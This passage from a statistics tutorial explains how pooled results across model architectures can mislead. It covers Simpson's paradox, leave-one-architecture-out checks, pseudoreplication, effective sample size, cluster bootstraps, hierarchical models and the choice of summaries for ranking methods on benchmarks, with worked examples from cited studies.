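- method A: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%;
- method B: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%.

In the Berkeley example, Buyl and De Bie weight each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together, which gives women the higher average acceptance rate. The same procedure gives methods A and B their equal-weight rates of 35% and 27.5%, because the two methods together have 1,000 comparisons on each architecture.

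If one method hurts less often on every architecture, it has the lower pooled hurt rate under any mix of architectures applied to both methods. Otherwise, the mix can determine which method looks better. Suppose method A hurts 10% of the time on convolutional networks and 60% on transformers, while method C hurts 5% and 70% of the time. With equal weights, the pooled rates are 35% for A and 37.5% for C. With 80% convolutional networks, they are 20% for A and 18% for C. C has the lower rate when convolutional networks make up more than two thirds of the mix. No statistical rule can settle which mix is right, so the paper should state its mix and report the separate rates to let readers calculate pooled rates for other mixes.

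Standardisation also requires comparisons for each method on every architecture in the mix. If nobody ran method B on a state-space model, no weighting can supply the missing rate. The team can run those comparisons or limit its claim to the architectures where both methods have comparisons.

Architecture is a sensible variable to split by because researchers choose it before training, and it can affect both which method they try and how often that method hurts. *De-paradox Tree* describes this pattern, an imbalance in a common cause, as the most widely discussed source of Simpson's paradox. Splitting by something the method changes can create a new error. For example, if a method makes more runs diverge, separate hurt rates for finished and diverged runs would hide that harm. Standardising by architecture does not remove other differences, such as harder datasets or a different training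 recipe for one of the methods.

### How one architecture carried a result

Even when every architecture has the same number of runs, a pooled rate can mislead if one architecture takes part in most of the comparisons. Coakley and Gundersen used 100 seeds in each cell to test whether smaller forecasting models vary less from seed to seed. They compared every pair of architectures trained on the same dataset and forecast length. The model with fewer parameters had the lower standard deviation in 111 of 138 comparisons, or 80%. A test that treats the comparisons as independent coin tosses gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³.

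However, the 138 comparisons come from only four architectures, which form six pairs. With 24 combinations of dataset and forecast length there would be 144 comparisons, but iTransformer ran out of GPU memory in two settings, which removes six. The published standard deviations allow a separate count for each pair:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Comparisons | Smaller model had the lower spread |
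|---|---|---|---|
| NLinear | Autoformer | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| TSMixer | Autoformer | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| iTransformer | Autoformer | 22 | 22 (100%) |
| NLinear | TSMixer | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| NLinear | iTransformer | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| TSMixer | iTransformer | 22 | 9 (41%) |

(In the last row, the rounded figures tie once. The published total of 111 implies that the smaller model's spread was lower.)

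Giving each pair equal weight doesn't help, because the pairs already have almost equal counts and the average is again 80%. The imbalance comes from Autoformer, which is the largest of the four models in every setting. It takes part in 70 of the 138 comparisons and had the higher spread in all 70. The study therefore counts one fact, that Autoformer's results vary a lot, 70 times as evidence about model size.

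A leave-one-architecture-out check exposes this. The analyst removes one architecture, recalculates the result, puts it back and repeats the procedure for the others:

| Architecture left out | Smaller model had the lower spread |
|---|---|
| None | 111 of 138 (80%) |
| Autoformer | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| NLinear | 55 of 68 (81%) |
| TSMixer | 60 of 68 (88%) |
| iTransformer | 66 of 72 (92%) |

Coakley and Gundersen acknowledge that the most extreme models, Autoformer and NLinear, largely drove their results on size, and that the one pair without either was nearly balanced. In the check on the standard deviation, Autoformer alone appears to drive the result, since leaving out NLinear changes almost nothing. The separate pairs support their overall conclusion, that size does not reliably predict spread, much better than the pooled 80% does.

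Even the rate for a single pair of architectures can combine very different results across datasets. NLinear had a lower spread than TSMixer in 75% of their comparisons, but this combines 2 of 8 on the two datasets of hourly transformer temperatures with 16 of 16 on the other four datasets. If the study had included more hourly temperature data, the 75% would have been lower. A team with enough cells should also look at datasets within each architecture.

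For the 1,000-comparison example, the same check gives:

| Architecture left out | Pooled rate | Equal-weight rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 46.7% |
| Convolutional network | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| Transformer | 14.1% | 45.0% |
| State-space model | 16.3% | 30.0% |

The pooled rate triples when the convolutional network is left out, but barely changes when either of the two smaller groups is. The equal-weight rate ranges from 30% to 65% depending on which one is left out, so three such different architectures are too few to reliably estimate an average for architectures in general. Leaving out one architecture at a time can also miss a problem when two similar architectures are responsible for a result. If a study includes ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, leaving out either one keeps the other in, so the team should also leave out whole families.

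### Effects that change sign between model families

An average is least informative when a method helps some architectures and harms others. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a change separately for each training recipe, meaning the architecture, the data and every other controllable setting. The effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. A study that pools many model families estimates the average of these effects over whichever recipes it includes. That average applies to a particular model only if the model's effect equals it.

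Pooling more families can therefore make an estimate more precise but less relevant to any one of them. Separate estimates would avoid this, but König and colleagues note that they require more data from each family. They make this point about studies that analyse publicly available models instead of training new ones, where the mix of families depends on what companies release. The same arithmetic applies to a controlled experiment with 80% of its comparisons on one architecture.

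For example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with random rewards instead of rewards for correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B still rose by 21.4 points, while models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse. The paper attributes this to the training algorithm, which amplifies tendencies a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in a style like Python code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. A team that tests a new reward only on Qwen could credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

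*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen's base models and eventually lowered Llama's. But the two families may differ less sharply than these results suggest. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that later work found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and they consider the cause unsettled.

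Research on how language models follow instructions to cooperate offers a case with perfectly balanced counts. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. One line in the prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The table shows how much the "cooperative" line raised the share of cooperative moves, compared with the "selfish" line, at the eight larger payoff scales:

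| Model | Effect on the share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.68 |

Every model played the same number of games, so the pooled and equal-weight averages are both −0.11. When told to be cooperative, none of the five models showed the mild backfire that this average suggests. The average is negative only because of Qwen, and is +0.04 without it.

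Han and colleagues also varied the size of the payoffs, which in theory should not matter because the game stays the same. Cooperation changed with the payoffs in all five models, often in opposite directions. The pooled curve spans only 0.15 from its lowest to its highest point, less than the curves of three of the models, and Grok's curve spans 0.64. They also repeated their analyses leaving out one model at a time. In one analysis, the shared effect of payoff size was no longer significant without Grok. In another, which tested only for any pooled association, the association remained whichever model they left out.

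*Alignment Backfire* (2026) contains a weaker safety example. The study added the same alignment instructions to the prompts of several language models and checked whether they increased protective language. They did in Llama. In GPT-4o-mini, the amount of protective language was 0.74 times the baseline in Japanese and unchanged in English, and in Qwen it was 0.99 and 1.17 times the baseline. The four ratios for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen average 0.98, which looks like no effect. That may be correct, since the paper does not rule out that the instructions failed to influence these two models. Separate rates show where effects might differ, but each rate needs enough data to distinguish a real difference from noise.

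### Choosing the weights

The pooled rate is the right summary when the study's mix of architectures matches the intended use. If a company trains 80% convolutional networks, 15% transformers and 5% state-space models, it should expect the method to hurt in 19.5% of its runs. The equal-weight rate of 46.7% would overstate its risk.

Pooling also reduces noise from small groups. The equal-weight rate gives the state-space model's 50 comparisons a third of the total weight, so if all comparisons were independent, its standard error would be 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the pooled rate. If that architecture had only five comparisons, one additional hurt would raise the equal-weight rate by 6.7 points. This noise is a serious objection to equal weighting when the two rates are close, but in the example they are 27 points apart, far more than these standard errors can explain. If the architectures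 truly have the same hurt rate, both methods estimate it, and pooling is more precise.

Running more seeds on a favourable architecture doesn't change equal weights. But equal weights describe a user who is equally likely to train any architecture on the list, and few such users exist. Weights based on actual use are better when known. For an organisation that trains 30% convolutional networks, 60% transformers and 10% state-space models, the hurt rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 41%. Usage shares are hard to obtain for a whole field, and they go out of date as practitioners change architectures.

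A team can also report the rates without combining them. Any weighted average falls between the lowest and highest architecture rates, here 10% and 80%, so a team with no reason to prefer certain weights should report that range and the table of rates by architecture. This is usually the best choice when the method helps some architectures and harms others, because each user trains a specific architecture. If the team also wants a headline number, it should fix the weights before it sees the results so that it can't pick whichever average makes the method look better.

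### One architecture or two?

The equal-weight hurt rate depends on what the team counts as one architecture. In the invented study, the hurt rate is 20% for ResNet-18, 20% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-S. If these count as three architectures, the equal-weight rate is 40%. If the two ResNets count as one, the same runs give a rate of (20% + 80%)/2 = 50%.

Counting variants of one network as separate architectures can undo the effect of equal weighting. Suppose the 800 convolutional comparisons in the larger example came from eight variants of one network, each with 100 comparisons and a 10% hurt rate. Weighting every variant equally with the other two architectures gives (8 × 10% + 50% + 80%)/10 = 21%, close to the pooled rate of 19.5%. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, gives 46.7% again.

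Averaging by family makes sense if models in the same family behave alike, but the evidence for that is mixed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a safety audit of language models, found that refusal and compliance varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, across several generations and sizes. Its tests were inconclusive (p = 0.07 and 0.14) because each family had so few generations. In the experiments with random rewards, closely related models responded differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only marginal ones for the version further trained to follow instructions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, 5 billion training tokens apart. Given the same answers and the same random rewards, the later checkpoint gained more on average, and its results varied more.

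The right grouping therefore depends on both the method under test and the networks' design. A team can choose a grouping in advance and also report the rate under the main alternative. If a reader would make different decisions at 40% and 50%, the invented study has too few families to support a single number.

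## How uncertain is a rate when many runs share an architecture?

For the pooled hurt rate of 19.5% in the 1,000-comparison example, the usual formula for a proportion, which ignores architectures, gives a standard error of √(0.195 × 0.805/1,000) = 1.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 17% to 22%. The three architectures have hurt rates of 10%, 50% and 80%, all outside that interval, and a fourth architecture's rate may fall outside it too. The interval is narrow because the formula treats 800 comparisons on one convolutional network as 800 independent pieces of evidence about the method.

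### Pseudoreplication and the unit of analysis

Treating those comparisons as independent is pseudoreplication, as is treating a run's 10,000 graded images as independent. Comparisons on one architecture are correlated because whatever makes the method suit or not suit that network affects all of them, and a new seed doesn't change the architecture. After 800 comparisons, the team has a precise estimate of the convolutional network's hurt rate but has learned nothing about transformers.

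Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise researchers to decide first what will be new when someone uses the result, and to count that as the independent unit. In one of their examples, 600 segments of brain-wave recordings come from 30 people, so the study has 30 units for a claim about new people. Repeating the analysis doesn't help if it splits the data by segment, because segments from the same person end up in both the training and the test data. The scores may be very stable, but they don't show how well the model works on new people.

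By the same reasoning, the hurt-rate study has 800 units for a claim about its convolutional network but three for a claim about neural networks in general. A paper can also report results for more than one choice of unit. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats all of a language model's answers to one prompt as a single unit and also reports the finer analysis wherever the two differ.

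### Effective sample size

How much the extra runs are worth depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between architectures. If τ² is the variance between architectures and σ² the variance among runs of one architecture, then

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same architecture. At ρ = 0, the architecture makes no difference and every run counts as an independent observation. At ρ = 1, all runs of an architecture give the same result, so any run after the first adds no information.

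Suppose N observations come in groups of equal size m, and each observation has variance s². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. One group has m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρs², so its sum has variance ms²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Adding up the N/m independent groups and dividing by N² gives the variance of the overall mean:

(s²/N) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For independent observations it would be s²/N. The grouped data are therefore worth

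effective sample size = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. For 600 observations in groups of 20 with ρ = 0.6, this is 600/12.4, or about 48. The true standard error is √12.4 = 3.5 times the one that assumes independence.

These 600 observations could be the brain-wave segments, 20 from each of 30 people. At ρ = 1, the formula gives an effective sample size of 30, the number of people, so the number of groups is a cautious figure. Doubling the segments per person to 40 raises the effective sample size only from 48 to 49, and no number of segments can raise it above 30/0.6 = 50. Doubling the number of people instead raises it to 97.

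For groups of unequal size, m becomes Σm²/N, which is the size of the group that an average observation belongs to. In the study with 800, 150 and 50 comparisons, this is (640,000 + 22,500 + 2,500)/1,000 = 665. If each comparison scores 1 for a hurt and 0 otherwise, a standard analysis of variance estimates a variance of 0.117 between the architectures and 0.118 within them, so ρ is about 0.5. The effective sample size is

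1,000/(1 + 664 × 0.5) = 3.0.

The 1,000 comparisons provide about as much information as three independent ones. As an estimate for architectures in general, the pooled rate has a standard error of √(0.235/3.0) = 0.28, or 28 percentage points instead of 1.3. Three architectures give only a rough estimate of ρ, but the pooled rate would still be imprecise if ρ were much lower. Even at ρ = 0.1, the study's comparisons would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

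### Conclusions that depend on the unit

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four language models to play psychiatric patients and fill in a depression questionnaire. Each model answered 30 times for each of 120 demographic groups with each of two prompt styles, giving 28,800 responses. Treating these responses as independent would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small, so Keough analysed the average of each set of 30 answers.

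Those averages were not independent either, because each model supplied hundreds of them. Allowing for shared models and demographic groups increased the standard errors by a further factor of 1.8 to 4.7. The main result held after both corrections. The models exaggerated depression by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24, a large error even compared with the wider intervals.

Small effects are more fragile. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, compared two versions of a score used to choose which checkpoint of a training run to keep. The study had nine cells, each a dataset under one training condition, with five seeds and two selection rules per cell. That makes 90 pairs, but they come from only 45 training runs because both selection rules were applied to the same trained networks.

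The average difference in F1 was −0.0031. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.017 over the 90 pairs and p = 0.625 over the nine cell averages. Ahmadian had planned the test on 90 pairs before recognising the problem, and kept it in the paper as an example of pseudoreplication. The higher p-value is not evidence that the two scores work equally well, because five of the nine cell averages were exactly tied, and with only four differences left this test can't produce a p-value below 0.125.

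*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) follows 32.5 million lines of code, grouped into 120 software projects, to see which lines developers later removed. In a model that pooled all projects, lines inside loops appeared to last longer (p = 0.002) and lines in error-handling blocks appeared to be removed sooner (p = 0.02). Both effects disappeared when the model included a separate removal rate for each project. Projects that use many loops or error-handling blocks also differ in how much code their developers remove, so the pooled estimates mixed differences between projects with effects of the code itself.

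Gurov also measured how much the intervals change when the analysis allows for correlation between lines from the same project. For 15 effects on removal, they became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six effects remained significant. The p-value for the apparent effect of writing code at night rose from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22. Gurov concludes that when an effect varies between projects, the data are worth closer to 120 independent observations than to the hundreds of thousands of lines in the model.

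Ignoring the projects thus shifted some estimates, much as an unbalanced mix of architectures shifts a pooled hurt rate, and made nearly all of them look too precise. Wider intervals correct only the false precision, so a team with an unbalanced mix still has to decide how much weight to give each architecture.

### Averaging by architecture first

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per architecture and analyse those numbers as the data. Krishnamachari's tutorial describes this as almost always the right place for students with nested data to start. The standard error and the 95% interval are calculated in the same way as for seeds, with the K architecture results in place of the runs.

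If three architectures have hurt rates of 10%, 50% and 80%, the standard deviation is 35 points and the standard error is 20. With a multiplier of 4.30, the interval is 46.7% ± 87 points, which covers every possible rate. The study therefore can't estimate an average for architectures in general, however many seeds it uses.

Three architectures are enough for a useful interval if their results are similar. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) studied why text-to-speech systems get the number of repetitions wrong when a sentence repeats a word many times. They tested six released models from three architecture families. Each model read sentences with a repeated word and control sentences of the same length with no word twice in a row. When the word was repeated six or more times, the models read only 18.2% of the sentences exactly right, compared with 94.3%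 of the matching controls.

The gap between the two rates averaged 78.9 points in one family, 76.1 in another and 71.1 in the third. Borodin and colleagues calculated intervals for the average gap in several ways:

| Method | Groups | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family averages with a t multiplier | 3 families | 75.4 | 65.6 to 85.2 |
| Bootstrap over families | 3 families | 76.0 | 71.1 to 79.0 |
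| Cluster-robust error, by family | 3 families | 76.2 | 68.7 to 83.7 |
| Cluster-robust error, by model | 6 models | 76.2 | 63.2 to 89.2 |

All the intervals are far from zero, so the choice of method does not affect the main conclusion. But the widest interval is more than three times as wide as the narrowest, even though both use the same data.

Averaging within each architecture first gives every architecture equal weight, so those with few comparisons add noise. This matters little when the differences between architectures are much larger than the noise in their averages, as in the hurt-rate example.

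### Resampling whole architectures

The bootstrap can account for the grouping by drawing architectures instead of single runs. The team draws K architectures at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions of the bootstrap for grouped data. The cluster bootstrap draws groups at random and keeps all the observations in each. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the observations within each drawn group, which gives a more conservative interval.

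Researchers must also decide which levels to redraw. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), about AI agents that operate software, warns that redrawing only individual attempts greatly understates the uncertainty. The paper proposes averaging within each app first, and redrawing the scenarios, settings and attempts within that app. The apps stay fixed, so the interval describes performance on those apps and not on software the agent has never used.

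The bootstrap is unreliable with few architectures. Three architectures allow 27 equally likely draws. One contains only the architecture with the lowest result, and another contains only the one with the highest. Each of these draws has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The interval for the equal-weight average therefore always runs from the lowest architecture's result to the highest. For the hurt rates that is 10% to 80%, and for the speech families it is 71.1 to 78.9, which matches the bootstrap row of the table almost exactly.

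This range is too narrow for a 95% interval. If the architectures come from a symmetric distribution, all three results lie on the same side of the true average with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the range contains the average only 75% of the time. Ahmadian saw similar instability with eight cells. For one of the two base scores tested, the bootstrap interval excluded zero but the t interval included it. Ahmadian took this as a sign that the bootstrap was unreliable with so few cells.

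### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimate as it is and correct only its uncertainty. The method adds up the deviations from the overall average within each architecture, so that related errors accumulate instead of cancelling. If R_a is that sum for architecture a, the standard error of a pooled rate is

√(Σ R_a²)/N.

In the 1,000-comparison study, the convolutional network contributes 800 × (0.10 − 0.195) = −76, the transformer 150 × (0.50 − 0.195) = 45.75, and the state-space model 50 × (0.80 − 0.195) = 30.25. The standard error is √(76² + 45.75² + 30.25²)/1,000 = 0.094, or 9.4 points.

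That standard error is about seven times the naive figure but only a third of the 28 points found above. It is too low because the convolutional network supplies 80% of the data and pulls the overall average close to its own rate, which hides most of its deviation. When many architectures supply similar amounts of data, each has little effect on the average and the bias is small. Here, the usual correction, multiplying the variance by K/(K − 1), raises the standard error only to 11.5 points.

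The estimate is also noisy because it rests on just three squared sums, and a multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval even narrower. A t multiplier with K − 1 degrees of freedom helps with the noise but does not remove the bias. Keough had only four language models and did not trust cluster-robust intervals for comparisons between racial groups, so Keough reported each model's results separately.

The speech study shows how erratic these errors can be. Its interval is 15 points wide when grouped by family and 26 when grouped by model, although grouping by family allows for more dependence and would be expected to give the wider interval. One family contains two models with gaps of 92.2 and 60.0 points. These average 76.1, almost exactly the overall mean, so the difference between them disappears when the analysis groups by family. With only three families, such a coincidence can easily make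 the result look too certain. Borodin and colleagues sensibly quote the widest of their intervals in the main text.

### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates the average effect, the spread between architectures and the effect on each architecture together. Let d_ai be the difference between the new method and the baseline for seed i on architecture a. A simple model is

d_ai = μ + u_a + e_ai,
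u_a ~ Normal(0, τ²),
e_ai ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here μ is the average effect over architectures, u_a is how far architecture a departs from it, and e_ai is the noise from the seed. For a hurt rate, the data are counts:

hurts_a ~ Binomial(n_a, h_a),
log(h_a/(1 − h_a)) = μ + u_a,
u_a ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The second line uses the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every rate between 0 and 1.

The model pulls each architecture's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the architecture has few runs. This is partial pooling. If μ, τ and σ are known, the estimated effect for an architecture with n runs and an observed average of d̄_a is

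μ + w(d̄_a − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Suppose μ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and one architecture loses 1.0 point on average. With two seeds, w is 1/3 and the estimate is 0.0, because the loss could easily be noise. With 20 seeds, w is 0.83 and the estimate is −0.75. Without this adjustment, a team looking for harmed architectures among many with few seeds each would mostly pick out those whose seeds happened to do badly.

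In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) applied models of this kind, also called mixed-effects models, to compare language systems. Fixed effects are for things the study observes exhaustively, such as the two systems it compares, while random effects are for things it treats as a sample from a larger population, such as test sentences. To test whether the systems differ, Hagmann and colleagues fit one model that allows them to have different averages and one that does not, then compare how well the two models fit the data.

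The best trained version of a new text summariser scored 0.32 points higher than the best version of its baseline, on a standard measure where scores were about 44. The gain was significant at p < 0.0001, although the standardised effect was small (0.10). The significance test used the test texts as its units, so it supports a claim about those two trained models. The same approach can also include runs with other seeds and settings, which supports a claim about the training method.

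Hagmann and colleagues use the intraclass correlation to measure reliability. They want a high value, because it means that scores vary mainly with the difficulty of the test sentences and little with differences between training runs. A high value is a problem for a hurt rate pooled over architectures, because extra runs of the same architecture then add little information.

A team adapting such a model to architectures must let the method's effect vary between them. A model that gives each architecture its own baseline score but assumes the same effect everywhere would still treat 800 comparisons on one network as 800 separate pieces of evidence about that effect. Working with differences, as above, avoids this problem. Gurov's model had a related weakness because it gave each project its own removal rate but treated the lines within a project as otherwise independent. Gurov therefore advises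 readers to use the model's estimates but not its standard errors.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used a hierarchical model to compare pairs of classifiers across many datasets in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute released software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. One language model they tested answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, close to the reasoning score. The hierarchical model put the overall figure midway between the coding and reasoning scores, with an interval that included both.

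A simple average of the two domains would give the same midpoint. The wide interval is the useful part, but two domains provide almost no information about how much domains vary in general. The interval's width therefore depends heavily on the Bayesian model's prior, which states what values are plausible before seeing the data. Here the prior for the spread between domains had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which the data contradict, since the two observed scores were 1.8 apart.

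Hierarchical models seem steadier than resampling when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, compared four methods on question-answering tests and on tasks for AI agents. Estimates from the cluster bootstrap shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of more reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data.

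### Predicting the effect on a new architecture

A practitioner with a new architecture needs a wider interval than the one for the average effect. Even if the average were known exactly, the new architecture would depart from it by its own u_a. If the architectures' results roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each comes from many runs, the 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K).

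The 1 under the square root accounts for the new architecture's own deviation from the average, and 1/K accounts for the uncertainty of the average. Testing more architectures shrinks only the 1/K term and the multiplier t. For the three speech families, s is 3.95 points, so the interval is 75.4 ± 4.30 × 3.95 × 1.15, or about 56 to 95 points.

Borodin and colleagues made this prediction with a hierarchical model and got 65.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 93.3. The interval is much wider than 56 to 95 because their prior allowed families to differ far more than these three did. A tighter prior gave 26.6 to 90.9, and a much wider one gave −1.6 to 96.1, which includes a gap of zero. Three families are too few to show which prior is right, so publishing all three results, as they did, is good practice.

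They then tested the prediction on CosyVoice 2, a fourth architecture they had set aside until the analysis was final. Its gap was 64.4 points, within one point of the prediction. The closeness is mostly luck, since any gap between 6 and 93 points would have been consistent with the model. The test is good evidence that the problem extends to another architecture, but weak evidence that three families are enough to predict its size. They also conclude that only the direction of the gap generalises.

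A prediction for a new architecture is reasonable only if that architecture could plausibly have been in the original sample, and no formula can check this. The three families in the study generate speech step by step, with each step depending on earlier ones. Two systems that do not work this way, F5-TTS and VITS, had gaps of 60.0 and −6.7 points, and the VITS gap was outside the reported interval.

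### More seeds or more architectures?

The same model shows how to divide a budget. Suppose a team tests K architectures with n seeds each. The average for one architecture differs from μ because of the architecture, with variance τ², and because of its n seeds, with variance σ²/n. Averaging over K independent architectures divides both by K:

variance of the overall average = τ²/K + σ²/(Kn).

With Kn fixed at 30 runs of the new method, each compared with its own baseline run, the seed term is always σ²/30. Only the number of architectures changes the result. With τ = 2 and σ = 1:

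| Architectures | Seeds each | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.01 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Ten architectures with three seeds each give a standard error little more than half that of three architectures with ten seeds each. The confidence intervals differ even more because the t multiplier also falls, from 4.30 to 2.26, so the half-width is 5.0 points for three architectures and 1.5 for ten. Adding seeds cannot make three architectures as precise as ten, since even with unlimited seeds their standard error would be 2/√3 = 1.15.

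As the last column shows, spreading runs across many architectures makes the result for each one noisy. A team that wants to know whether the method harms one particular architecture needs many seeds on that architecture. With only one seed per architecture, the team also can't tell how much of the variation comes from the architectures and how much from the seeds.

The advantage of more architectures also depends on τ. If the method has nearly the same effect on every architecture, with τ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.22 for three architectures and 0.19 for ten. That reduction may be too small to justify adapting and tuning seven more networks.

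If setting up one more architecture takes the same resources as c comparisons, the most efficient number of seeds per architecture is (σ/τ) × √c. With c = 16 and σ = 1, this is two seeds when τ = 2 and 20 seeds when τ = 0.2. A team that does not know τ can first run a few seeds on several varied architectures and estimate τ from how much their averages differ beyond what the seed noise explains.

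### Architectures are chosen, not sampled

All these methods treat the tested architectures as a random sample from some population, but researchers pick architectures that are popular, that fit on their GPUs or that earlier papers used. One could object that τ then has no clear meaning, and that an interval for "architectures in general" describes a population nobody has defined.

The objection is sound, but it justifies the narrow interval only for claims about these three architectures. If no others are of interest, the three are fixed effects, so only the seeds vary and the equal-weight hurt rate of 46.7% has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the three represent a wider set of architectures, the standard error is 20 points. The smaller standard error is appropriate for the claim "averaged over these three architectures, the method hurt in 46.7% of comparisons", but not for "the method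 hurts about half the time", because readers will apply the second claim to networks the study never trained.

Some authors explicitly limit their claims. Keough says the intervals describe the four language models tested, not language models in general. Ahmadian's cells come mostly from two datasets under different conditions, and Ahmadian asks readers to treat the result as a case study of those two datasets.

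For a claim about new architectures, the tested ones probably can't be treated as a random sample. Teams usually develop a method on networks where it works and may drop those where it fails early, so the method tends to do better on the tested architectures than it would on new ones. Wider intervals do not correct this bias. A test on an architecture that played no part in development, with the prediction written down beforehand, avoids it, but provides only one observation.

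## How should results be combined when many methods are compared on many tasks?

A benchmark of 20 methods on 50 datasets produces 1,000 scores, but most readers only want to know which method is best. A hurt rate compares only one method with one baseline, so to rank many methods, researchers have to reduce each method's scores to one number. The common ways of doing this can produce different winners.

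### One table, four winners

Suppose four methods, P, Q, R and S, learn to play eight games. Each invented score is a percentage of a human player's score, so it can exceed 100:

| Method | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Game 7 | Game 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 400 | 15 | 25 |
| Q | 70 | 72 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| R | 40 | 50 | 60 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 70 | 72 |
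| S | 45 | 52 | 62 | 65 | 66 | 70 | 20 | 30 |

The usual summaries disagree about the winner:

| Summary | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 79.4 | 49.3 | 60.9 | 51.3 | P |
| Median score | 35.0 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 57.0 | Q |
| Interquartile mean | 36.3 | 57.0 | 63.8 | 56.0 | R |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.38 | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.00 | S |
| Mean win rate against the other three | 20.8% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 66.7% | S |

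P has the highest mean only because of game 6. Without that game, its mean is 33.6, the lowest of the four methods. Q has the highest median although it nearly fails on three games, and its median would still be 71 if it scored zero on all three. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of each method's scores, which here is four scores, so it includes one of Q's three near-failures. When there are several runs per game, it pools the scores from all runs and games before dropping the highest and lowest quarters.

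S has the best average rank even though it comes second on all eight games. Ranks also don't reflect the size of each difference. S beats R on six games by 1 to 5 points and loses the other two by 50 and 42 points.

A performance profile avoids choosing a single number. It is a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of scores above it:

| Threshold | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
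| Above 35 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Above 65 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Above 100 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

R is the safest choice, Q is the most likely to score above 65, and only P ever beats a human. But a profile does not show which game each score came from. For example, R's curve is never below S's, yet S scores higher on six of the eight games.

Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, found the same preference for consistency in TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models on 51 tabular datasets. When they added hypothetical models to the results, a model that came sixth on every dataset could take first place by average rank. Another came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, and it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five metrics. In a field of 28, a model that comes first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time has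 an average rank of 11.8.

That is reasonable if a user wants one default model for unknown data. A user who can try several models on each dataset needs to know which models are sometimes the best. Tschalzev and colleagues therefore count the datasets on which a model is significantly better than all others. RealMLP, which led the leaderboard when TabArena was published, was never the single best model by this count. But adding a near-copy of a model can reduce the original's count to zero, so this measure also depends on which models are compared.

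### How other competitors change the order

Average rank and mean win rate always give the same order when every method has a score on every task. A method in position r among M methods beats M − r of its M − 1 competitors, so

mean win rate = (M − average rank)/(M − 1).

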